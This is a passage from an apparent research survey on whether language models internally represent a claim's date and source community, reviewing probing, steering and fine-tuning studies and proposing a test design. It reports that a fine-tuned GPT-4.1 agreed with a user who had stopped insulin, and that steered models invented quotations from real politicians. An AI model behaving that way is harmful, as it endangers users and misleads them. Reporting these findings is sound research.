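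Unlike a search of the training data for exact text, the method should also pick up reworded versions of a claim, since these should raise the claim's probability too. But it would count people who debunk the claim along with people who believe it. It also recovers dates by comparing many models, so its results would be useful for checking a probe but wouldn't show that one ordinary model keeps track of dates.

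### Asking a modern model to write as of another time

Training a model for each period is expensive, so researchers have tested whether an ordinary model can match a period when instructed to. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it each book's date, and asked it to continue them. They used a separate classifier to estimate the date of each continuation from its style, then compared the distribution of these estimates with the distribution for real passages. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

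GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example passage and 0.350 with twenty, and its continuations mostly looked like 21st-century prose. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages.

The classifier could judge only style, so the researchers also chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. One explained beriberi, a disease that doctors often attributed to a fungus. Another imagined a colourful sunrise on the moon, since nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. Experts read four answers to each question and picked the one they thought was authentic. They chose the real passage 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent. Fine-tuning on a few hundred passages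 had therefore given the model some of the period's beliefs as well as its style, though not enough to match the real text.

Newer models do much better from a prompt alone. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a context, such as "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". In the hardest questions, the model has to write a passage or a line of dialogue that fits the context. Claude models scored these answers by comparing them with real passages and wrong answers, on a scale where an average real passage gets 90. To judge style, one classifier estimated the text's date and another scored, out of 100, how much it resembled human writing of the period.

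| Model | Fit to context | Dating error (years) | Resemblance to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 32.9 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 53.8 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

GPT-4o's prose looked 79 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's looked only 4 years too modern. The 2025 finding that prompting fails therefore no longer holds for how old a model's style seems. The passages still read as pastiche. Characters in the models' fiction say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period wouldn't, and the women can be exaggeratedly pious. But the models can often recognise such faults. When reasoning models had to choose between the real answer and a poor answer of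 their own, they chose the real one 71 to 84 percent of the time.

The most relevant result for provenance is that GPT-5.4 scored lower when it was given the right questions with the wrong contexts. Its score for fit fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its score for factual and reasoning questions fell from 93.1 to 85.9. The model clearly uses information about when and where a text comes from if the prompt supplies it. But the contexts combined the date with nationality, genre and the writer's background, so the test doesn't show how much the date contributed.

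Talkie's poor results in the table partly reflect its difficulty in following instructions. When Underwood and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the real answers, Talkie's base version came first. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, it ranked the real answer as most probable 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for a model of the same design trained on web text. Qwen2.5 72B did so only 10.8 percent of the time, worse than guessing, because it assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers in modern prose. A modern model can therefore produce a passable imitation of writing from 1884 without assigning realistic probabilities to what people wrote then, and tracing a claim depends on those probabilities.

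### Why a prompt cannot remove later knowledge

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that the difficulty is fundamental. A researcher who wants a forecast as of 2010 needs a model whose weights reflect only what people knew by then. The instruction "use only data before 2010" changes the model's input but not its weights. The researcher can't tell from the output alone whether a correct forecast came from good reasoning or from memory of the outcome, or whether a wrong one came from setting later knowledge aside or only from imitating a worse forecaster.

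GPT-4o was told to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent. Growth exceeded that rate in about half of the quarters. The model was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0 percent after it, so the instruction made no visible difference in this test. After the model's real cutoff in October 2023, it was right for 40 percent.

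Removing names and dates from the text doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of calls between companies and investors with the names, numbers, places and dates masked. The model identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one transcript. It named the correct quarter and year for Apple's calls 93.2 percent of the time. It was also nearly perfect at dating major front-page headlines.

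These results are among the clearest signs that a model can report when a text was circulating, even without explicit dates. The transcripts are long, though, and each describes the business of a particular quarter, so the event date and the circulation date nearly coincide. GPT-4o may also have read the originals in training and recognised them. A one-sentence claim that thousands of people repeated for years gives a model much less evidence of when it was circulating.

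## How models represent communities and viewpoints

A date probe's error is easy to measure because years are numbers. Communities have no natural scale, and most research on whether models represent who would make a statement has instead used political ideology, which political scientists have long measured on a left-right scale.

### Politicians and news outlets on one scale

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the DW-NOMINATE scores of 552 politicians from the Congress of 2019 to 2021. These scores place US lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. The researchers prompted three small chat models, including Llama-2 7B, to generate a statement by each politician, and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They then fitted a separate linear probe to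 each attention head (1,024 in Llama-2 7B) to predict the politician's score, using ridge regression as Gurnee and Tegmark did for dates.

On politicians left out of the fitting, predictions from the best heads had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Probes fitted to shuffled scores reached about 0.15. However, a probe that detected only a politician's party could do just as well. Its rank correlation would be √3/2, or about 0.87, if the two parties were the same size and every Republican scored higher than every Democrat. The 0.85 therefore doesn't show by itself that the probes can tell a moderate from a hardliner in the same party.

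The models might also have memorised the scores, which are published online. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to 400 news outlets, using prompts that began an answer with "[outlet] reported that". The combined prediction of the 32 best heads had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by Ad Fontes Media, a company that has politically balanced panels rate news articles. So the probes detected something that politicians and news outlets share. But the prompts named each politician or outlet, and plenty of text explicitly describes Fox News as conservative, so the models needn't have inferred its slant from what it publishes.

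Kim and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. They added each probe's weights to the activations of its head, scaled by the typical variation in those activations and by a strength α from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). They generated 1,134 short essays on nine political issues, and GPT-4o rated the slant of each on a seven-point scale. On a sample, its ratings closely matched those of ten people. When they changed at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and slant was 0.61 for Llama-2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion. It also worked for Llama-2 on an event the model had never read about, a car workers' strike that took place after its training data ended.

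### Recognising a party from one tweet

A probe that needs only the text is closer to what a test of provenance requires, because forum posts rarely come with a politician's name attached. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict the party of a tweet's writer from the activations at the last token, using a public dataset of 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. At layer 18 of 32, the AUC was 0.945, which means the probe would score a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the model was prompted for the party directly, its answers were correct for only 64.4 percent of tweets. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much more information about party can be decoded from the activations than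 appears in the model's answers.

It's less clear what the probe detects beyond the words of the tweet. In the first five layers the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.70, which Tam takes as a sign that those layers capture little beyond surface wording. But in the earliest layers the last token's representation contains very little information from the rest of the tweet, so the low scores there don't show how well a classifier given all the words would do. The members also averaged hundreds of tweets each. If the training and test data both contained tweets by the same person, the probe could have learned the habits of individual politicians.

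Tam trained sparse autoencoders to break the direction into parts. These resemble the transcoders described earlier but reproduce a layer's activations instead of an MLP's output. Five of the ten features with the most weight responded almost exclusively to one party. One of them responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its thirty strongest examples all pointed in the Republican direction. Republicans presumably wrote most such tweets after Joe Biden took office in January 2021, so this partisan feature may partly encode a date. A probe for communities could easily pick up dates in the same way, and vice versa.

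Tam then pushed the activations along the direction while the model completed 150 prompts. When steered left, the model completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" by citing a study from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, which found that the raise would benefit about 41 million workers. When steered right, it cited a study from the libertarian Cato Institute that put the cost at $1,200 a year for the average family. In other completions, the model attributed invented quotations to real politicians and commentators.

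Changing the viewpoint also changed which sources the model cited, which is the experiment's most interesting result for provenance. The model seems to link positions with the people and organisations that hold them, but the link was unreliable. When the topic was adding judges to the Supreme Court, steering the model left produced a quotation in which Barack Obama called the idea a "grave threat" to democracy, and steering it right produced a complaint about a power grab by Trump. Tam gives examples rather than a success rate, so it's hard to say how often the sources fit the viewpoint.

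### What changes when a model adopts a viewpoint

Both of these studies treat a viewpoint as a direction that one can add to a model's activations. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether adopting a viewpoint also changes how a model relates other concepts to each other. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond either "as an American liberal Democrat" or "as an American conservative Republican", then recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, from ten pairs of opposites each:

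axis = the average of (activation for one word − activation for its opposite)

Without any instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). With the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were nearer to "good" (0.75). With the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (0.79).

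It isn't surprising that a model instructed to be a Democrat associates liberals with good things. A comparison with real partisan text is more informative. Kozlowski and colleagues trained one set of word embeddings on 69 million tokens of liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and another on the same amount of conservative text. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they calculated

difference = cos(axis 1, axis 2) for liberals − cos(axis 1, axis 2) for conservatives

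where the cosine is 1 if two axes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The differences between Llama's two personas had a correlation of 0.67 with the differences between the two sets of embeddings. Across eight models the average was 0.64. A one-sentence instruction therefore partly recreates the associations that each side makes in its own writing, and these go well beyond the names of the parties. For example, "hard" was much more closely aligned with "strong" under the conservative persona than under the liberal one.

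The personas also affected whether probes of the model's activations classified statements as true. Kozlowski and colleagues trained three kinds of truth probe, without a persona, on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia. The probes each classified 94 to 99 percent of new statements correctly. They then applied the probes to 360 statements on divisive topics, such as whether massive fraud occurred in the 2020 election. For statements that liberals typically endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86 percent without a persona, 98 percent with the liberal persona, and well below 50 percent with the conservative one. The probabilities shifted in the opposite direction for statements that conservatives typically endorse, although the probe still classified many of these as false with the conservative persona.

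Accuracy on the uncontroversial statements remained high, except with the conservative persona, where the accuracy of the probe built from autoencoder features fell from 97 to 88 percent. The effect on divisive statements wasn't universal, since the linear probe's output in Gemma 3 4B moved significantly in the wrong direction for conservative statements.

On contested claims, then, a truth probe partly detects whether the persona would agree. The persona may change how the model represents the claim itself, but the probes used the last token before the model's answer, so they may have detected only the upcoming "yes" or "no". The instruction also stated the viewpoint, so the experiment doesn't show whether a claim on its own activates the viewpoint of the people who hold it.

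### From economics to everything else

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested that reverse direction by giving a model claims and looking at the viewpoint that followed. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and academic, with no mention of parties or politicians. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked about other subjects. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge and scored the political lean of each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left):

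shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

Across subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, the average shift was −0.186 for the right-leaning version and +0.168 for the left-leaning one. Even answers about holidays and food shifted, while answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely did. The pattern was the same with judges from other companies and with multiple-choice questions. Some answers were extreme. For example, the left-leaning version argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 12B, at −0.04 and +0.09.

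Fine-tuning on musical preferences had a similar effect. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers that favoured country music, and separately on 100 that favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. The first model moved to the political right on other subjects, and the second moved to the left.

Another version of the experiment tested science and pseudoscience, using 100 questions on food safety. One set of answers was accurate, one was pseudoscientific, and one was accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine. After training on the pseudoscientific answers, GPT-4.1 became far more credulous about health, history and the weather. Its score for pushing back when users described dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.10. When one user had stopped taking insulin in the belief that blocked chakras cause diabetes, the model agreed.

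These shifts are harder to interpret than the political ones because answers to the control questions also shifted, by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score on a school mathematics test also fell by 16 percentage points, so some of the change probably came from general damage to the model.

The set with accurate answers in a wellness voice is more useful. Training on it left the mathematics score intact, but the score for pushing back fell to 0.58. Since those answers contained no false claims, the model must have picked up the credulity from their style. (The controls again moved, by 0.27.)

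### Are claims stored with an outlook?

The economics answers didn't discuss crime or the environment, so training GPT-4.1 on claims about taxes should not have changed its answers on those subjects if it had stored each claim separately. But people who favour lower taxes often share other opinions, so training on one opinion could raise the probability the model assigns to the kind of writer who holds it, and therefore to that writer's other opinions. Betley and colleagues explained the effect of the old bird names in the same way, and the hypothesis that models learn truthfulness by grouping reliable writers together also depends on this argument.

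A comparison with prompting only partly fits this explanation. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1. This reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects, it generally shifted answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but much less, especially for the right-leaning examples. So the original model may already contain the associations, but fine-tuning strengthens them considerably.

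One other explanation that could account for at least some of the results is that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. On questions designed to elicit hard-right views, the right-leaning version scored 0.28 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original model. But it also scored 0.31 on questions designed to elicit hard-left views, not far below the left-leaning version's 0.37. A model that had simply become right-wing shouldn't score that high on hard-left questions. Weakened safety training probably explains a good part of the extreme answers, though it can't explain why the two versions shifted in opposite directions on average.

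Word associations may also play a role. In questions about physical directions, the right-leaning models were more likely to choose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard", and the left-leaning models were less likely to. Political views don't explain these preferences. Graham and colleagues also mention research on features that overlap inside a model, where strengthening one feature strengthens its neighbours. This might not be a competing explanation, because two features may overlap precisely when the same people write about both subjects.

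The models may also have adopted a specific character instead of an ideology. A version trained on snobbish answers about classical music gave conservative answers on transgender people but moved left on the environment. The right-leaning economics version engaged with race science when the question sounded academic, but resisted conspiracy theories. Graham and colleagues conclude in their workshop slides that the models "seem to adopt specific personas" and that the mechanism is unknown. They measured only what the models wrote, so the experiments can't show where in the activations a claim and an outlook are connected.

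I find the result on style the hardest to square with claims being the only thing that carries an outlook.

### Named forums, websites and publishers

An ideology score gives far too little information to identify a writer's community. Knowing which of two parties a writer belongs to provides at most 1 bit, while picking out one of 1,000 equally likely communities takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A Republican senator and a user of /pol/ might have had similar scores in October 2017, but only the /pol/ user was likely to be reading Q's posts.

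Even for ideology, a single scale can mislead. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides political opinions into economic, diplomatic, civil and social ones, partly because real parties can lean left on some and right on others. France's National Front, for example, is usually called far right but supported left-leaning economic policies. In Llama 3 8B, the internal representations of right-leaning statements about markets partly overlapped with those of left-leaning statements about civil liberties. Conspiracy theories may need their own scale, since the model that Graham and colleagues trained on pseudoscience endorsed challenges to the mainstream from both the left and the right.

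A few searches found no probe that predicts a particular forum, website or publisher from a model's activations. The nearest result is for individual journalists. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used 2,157 articles by 13 *Guardian* writers and trained probes to identify the writer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's activation at the hundredth token. In later layers the probes were right every time, while guessing among 13 equally common writers would be right about 8 percent of the time. However, the probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes. Journalists also tend to have their own subjects, so a classifier that saw only the words might do very well too. Because every article came from the same newspaper, the test can't show whether activations identify the publisher.

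Older research on Reddit shows that the text of a comment often gives away its forum. *Improving Context Aware Language Models* (2017) describes models that received the name of each comment's forum during training. To guess where a new comment came from, the researchers calculated its perplexity under each of eight forums and picked the lowest:

guess = the forum s with the lowest perplexity(comment | s)

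Knowing the forum helped most when its topic was narrow, as with professional wrestling, and less for general forums about pictures or videos. A probe of communities could therefore score well by recognising topics instead. *Suum Cuique* (2022) trained classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, to recognise groups of forums whose users share a cultural or ethnic heritage. However, fine-tuning a model to recognise communities doesn't show that it represented them beforehand.

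*Handle with CARE* (2026) tests newer models on 207 Reddit forums, but through the comments they write. Each model comments on a news article when given no information about the forum, only its name, or its name and official description. The researchers compare the results with real comments from that forum. An improvement from the name alone would show that a model can use what it has learned about a community, but not whether it recognises the community when nobody names it.

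Published collections of autoencoder features could contain features for communities. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features, has one for Gemma 2 9B with the automatically generated label "conspiracy theories, Deep State". Another in a different version of the model responds to mentions of conspiracy theories, and Gemma 2 2B has a similar one. Judging by their labels, these features represent a topic, so they would presumably be active for a newspaper's debunking of QAnon as well as for a believer's post. Features specific to Reddit or 4chan may well exist, since nobody seems to have searched these collections systematically for them. Neuronpedia now includes features for Olmo 3, which would be a good place to look because Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models. A researcher could take documents from one forum's web address and check whether any feature responds to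 them but not to other sites' pages on the same topic.

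## How to test for a claim's date and source directly

Researchers can decode the rough year of a headline from a model's activations, and a politician's party from a single tweet. Neither result shows that a model links one claim to one year and one community, because the topic, vocabulary or names in a text can be enough to identify the year or party.

Dates and communities also have to vary independently. If all the /pol/ claims in a test came from 2017 and all the Reddit claims from 2012, a probe that detected only the year would get every community right.

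### A test on medical claims

The best existing template for such a test comes from medicine. A medical claim's wording need not reveal how strong the evidence for it is, just as it need not reveal the claim's date or source. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected 45,134 claims from six public sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale of evidence strength, from high to very low. Linear probes then predicted the grade from the activations at each claim's last token, in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

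The study measures success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the same as the AUC that Tam used for tweets. To separate "high" claims from the rest, a probe gives every claim a score, and

AUROC = P(a random high claim scores above a random other claim) + ½ × P(they tie)

Suppose two high claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each high claim with each of the others gives six pairs. The high claim has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 83 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, however rare the high claims are. With four grades, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each grade against the other three.

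The probes' median over the 22 models was 71.8 percent, but a classifier that saw only the words of each claim reached 78.9. The classifier used TF-IDF, which counts the words and short strings of letters in a text and gives rare ones more weight. When Tayebi Arasteh combined its output with the activations, the result was worse than the classifier alone in all 22 models. The probes also did badly on new material. Their median fell to 58.0 when whole medical topics were left out of training, and to 52.0, about the same as guessing, when a whole grading system was left out.

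The data explain much of this. About 96 percent of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database of clinical trials, and their grades rank the trials by a program's estimate of their risk of bias. Of the 513 claims graded high, 395 concern medical practices that a later trial overturned. These texts have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for the Trialstreamer claims, and the paper's example includes the words "This is a reversal of". A probe would almost certainly separate them from the rest. If it separated all the high claims perfectly, it would need to average only 62 percent on the other three grades to reach 71.8 overall. Within a single source, the median was 59.9.

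The models' own answers were no better. When asked to choose one of the four grades, the models were right 22.2 percent of the time (the median over the models that gave usable answers), while random answers would be right 25 percent of the time. The probes were right 47.1 percent of the time, but a probe that always output "low" would have done slightly better, because 48.5 percent of the test claims had that grade. The rank correlations with the true grades are more convincing evidence that the probes outperformed the models' answers, at 0.34 for the probes and −0.03 for the stated grades. Pushing the activations along the grade direction didn't affect the models' expressed certainty any more than pushing them along a random direction.

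A test of provenance needs to balance true and false claims within each year and community, as Tayebi Arasteh did within each evidence grade. In the full collection, the direction for evidence grade also predicted whether a claim was true, with an AUROC of 84.2, because the two labels were correlated. On a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the same direction's AUROC fell to 50.4, which is about chance. Without the balanced set, Tayebi Arasteh might have concluded that models represent "well supported" and "true" as the same thing.

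### Counting only what the activations add

The clinical study is an extreme case, but wording usually accounts for a large part of a probe's success. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes had to identify which of ten emotions a text described. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent for a TF-IDF classifier and 63.6 percent for the best probe. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used exam-style questions at six levels of difficulty. There, guessing would be right 16.7 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the classifier and 90 percent for the best probe. In both cases, the TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word frequencies, achieved about four-fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing.

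The wording baseline needs enough training data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 after training on 500 labelled examples, and 0.904 with about 5,000. If a researcher trains the baseline on too few claims, the activations will seem to add more than they do. The same study found that activations added 13 points for sentiment, where individual words are less reliable clues.

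Even a good baseline can mislead if one simply subtracts its score from the probe's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that contains a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't settle it. Such words are fairly rare, so a probe of that representation would do worse than a baseline that only sees the word, even though the representation contains exactly what the baseline lacks. They therefore train one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together:

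gain = performance(words and activations) − performance(words alone)

In their own experiments on RoBERTa, an older language model, simple subtraction suggested that the later layers lose information about parts of speech, but conditional probing showed that they lose mainly what the word itself already reveals.

In the clinical study, the combined classifier scored 5.6 points below the one that used the words alone, so by this standard the activations added nothing. The drop was probably due to overfitting, since extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse, and the combined classifier had hundreds or thousands of activation weights to fit alongside a wording score. A fairer test would penalise the activation weights more heavily and choose the penalty on separate claims.

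It also helps to include cases where the wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* tested whether models represent what a request requires, such as looking something up. Part of its data has eight requests for every scenario, one for each combination of labels, so that the subject doesn't reveal the labels. It also includes 220 deceptive requests. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a question about live inventory, but the request itself contains the number. On these deceptive requests, the probes beat the best text-only baseline by 20 to 24 percentage points, which is much stronger evidence that models represent the requirement than a high score on ordinary requests.

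### Decoding a year without being able to change it

Even if a probe beats the wording baseline, that would not show whether the model uses the information. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that the answer can depend on how one fits the probe. They used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted probes for the person's birth year to Llama-2 7B's activations at the end of the name. To test a probe's direction, they replaced one person's value along that direction with another's and checked whether the decade the model predicted moved to the second person's.

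| Direction | Error in decoding the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Fitted to the effect of the swap | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both columns give squared errors, the first in standardised units and the second in decades. The probe that decoded the year best had no effect on the output error, which was 13.7 with or without the swap. The ridge probe roughly halved that error.

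The reason is in the formula for the probe's weights. Along each of the main directions in which the activations vary,

weight = covariance with the year / (variance of the activations + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is 0 for ordinary least squares. Suppose that the activations along a useful direction have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the year (scaled to have a variance of 1). The direction's weight without a penalty is 0.25. Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the year and a variance of only 0.0001. With 8,000 examples, chance alone gives it a covariance of about 0.00011, and so a weight of about 1.1, more than four times that of the useful direction. With the penalty Emneby and colleagues chose (λ = 10,000), the weights become 0.19 and 0.00009.

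For Llama-2, testing the probes on new people would have revealed the problem, because the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same kind of test would not have worked in a small network that Emneby and colleagues also studied, where the least-squares probe predicted new examples better than the ridge probe but still had almost no effect on the output. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well the intervention works. They chose it using the same data they used to report the results, so the ridge probe's advantage may be slightly smaller in practice.

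Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression too, so this isn't a reason to dismiss their date probes. But even the best direction left a squared error of 6.4, or a typical error of about 25 years. This kind of steering can't yet distinguish 2017 from 2019, even for something as well documented as a birth year.

### Comparing a probe with the model's own answers

How one obtains a model's answers can affect whether its activations seem to contain more information than those answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers across 50 multiple-choice questions. They used the resulting direction to choose answers to new questions. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of school science questions from 41.0 to 61.1 percent. On TruthfulQA, a test built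 around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 28.7 to 80.4 percent.

Both comparisons used a single measure of the model's output as the baseline, the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. That measure scored only 28.7 to 39.5 percent on TruthfulQA across the five models tested, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline.

The advantage also disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. The model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose one. The chosen answers were right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for answers built by taking the most probable token at each step. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7 percent. The researchers attribute the failure to the format, since the written answers were longer and more varied than the multiple-choice answers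 used to find the direction.

Other studies found that activations add less after accounting for the model's output or the prompt. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for a model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60 percent of the signal that probes use to detect errors. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), activations improved on output-based detection for both models and both tasks, but only by 0.002 to 0.06 in AUROC. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations added at most about 3 points to features of the prompt when predicting whether an answer would be correct. It argues that correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

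A claim's provenance is also a relation between the claim and the world. But we have some reason to expect pretraining to produce a representation of it, because the date and the community help to predict the next words. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) is a counterexample to the pessimistic results. Linear models fitted to language models' activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did, particularly for less common statistics. Obscure rumours may be more like those less common statistics than like school science.

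### Ten years and five forums

A direct test could cover the ten years from 2013 to 2022 and five communities. Reddit forums that were active throughout, such as r/conspiracy and r/AskReddit, are convenient because an archive records the date and forum of each comment. That makes 50 combinations, so a probe guessing at random would get both the year and the forum right 2 percent of the time.

1. **Choose the claims.** Pick 20 topics, such as vaccines or elections, and find two claims on each topic for every combination of year and forum. That makes 2,000 claims. Most of a claim's documents should fall within its combination, which a search of an open model's training data can check. Claims whose origin journalists or encyclopedias have described should go into a separate set, because a model could have learned their provenance as an ordinary fact.
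2. **Remove the style.** Rewrite each claim as a plain sentence, in five versions, without dates, slang or forum names. Whoever rewrites it shouldn't know where it came from.
3. **Hold out topics.** Fit the classifiers on 16 topics and test them on the other four, then rotate until every claim has been in a test set once.
4. **Fit the wording baseline.** Give one classifier only the words and another the words and the activations. The gain is the difference between them.

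The second step needs its own check, because the rewriting has failed if a classifier can still date the claims from their vocabulary or style. Estimating a document's date from its vocabulary is an established task. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of questions about time, describes a 2005 method that finds the period when a document's words were most common. Style can be a subtler clue. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tries to classify papers at a computing conference as written before or after the arrival of language models, using only the frequencies of 157 function words (words like "the" and "of" that don't indicate the subject).

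Names are harder to remove, since replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "a politician" makes a different claim. It would be better to choose claims in which the same names recur across years and forums. This will be the hardest requirement to meet, because people talk about whoever is in the news.

A probe may also memorise individual claims. To address this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training the same probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Here, each claim would get a random year and forum, the same for all five of its versions. If the probe then scored well above 2 percent, some versions of the same claim must have ended up in both the training and test sets.

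The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Classifier | Year and forum both right | Claims out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2% | 40 |
| Words alone | 12% | 240 |
| Activations alone | 14% | 280 |
| Words and activations | 18% | 360 |

The activations were seven times as accurate as guessing, but the result that counts is the 6-point gain over the words alone. Subtracting the second row from the third would give only 2 points and miss information that is in the activations but not in the words.

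Whether a gain of 6 points is more than noise depends on its standard error. If the predictions are right for 200 claims only with the activations and for 80 only without them, the standard error of the difference is about √280, or 17 claims, which is 0.8 points. The true uncertainty would be larger because claims on the same topic aren't independent, so it should be estimated by resampling whole topics.

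The combined score also doesn't show how well the classifier predicts the year and how well it predicts the forum. An accuracy of 18 percent could come from getting the year right 45 percent of the time and the forum 40 percent, or from getting the year right 90 percent of the time and guessing the forum. The test therefore has to measure the gain over the wording baseline separately for years and for forums.

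### A model that has never seen the claim

Even a clear gain might come from general knowledge. A model trained on a lot of Reddit could infer that a claim sounds like r/conspiracy during an election year without having retained anything about that claim. Running the same test on a model whose training data ended before the claim appeared would show whether general knowledge explains the gain.

Van Adrichem and colleagues list suitable open models. Pythia's training data ended in September 2020, and that of OLMo-7B, an early model in Ai2's series, ended in early 2023. Claims from 2021 and 2022 should therefore be missing from Pythia's training data but present in OLMo-7B's. The comparison should use only claims from those two years. If it included earlier claims, the later ones might be identifiable from Pythia's activations just because they contained unfamiliar names.

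The two models differ in other ways too, so they also need a comparison on years that both have read about. With two years and five forums, guessing is right 10 percent of the time. In this invented example there are 400 claims in each column:

| Classifier | Claims from 2016–2017 | Claims from 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 22% | 22% |
| Words and Pythia activations | 29% | 24% |
| Words and OLMo-7B activations | 30% | 30% |

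OLMo-7B is ahead by 1 point on the claims that both models could have read and by 6 points on those that only it could have read. The remaining 5 points are evidence that it retained something about when and where those particular claims circulated. But 5 points are only 20 claims. If the two models' classifiers disagreed on 40 claims in each column, the standard error would be about 9 claims, so this control would need several times as many. (Dated-corpus models saved month by month would be better matched, but training in date order could leave traces that a probe mistakes for a date.)

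A failure to find any gain would be hard to interpret without a positive control. Researchers could further train a copy of the model on invented claims, each placed in posts from one forum and year. If the probe couldn't recover the date and source of those claims either, its failure on real claims would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent when and where they circulated.

### Changing the date and asking for it

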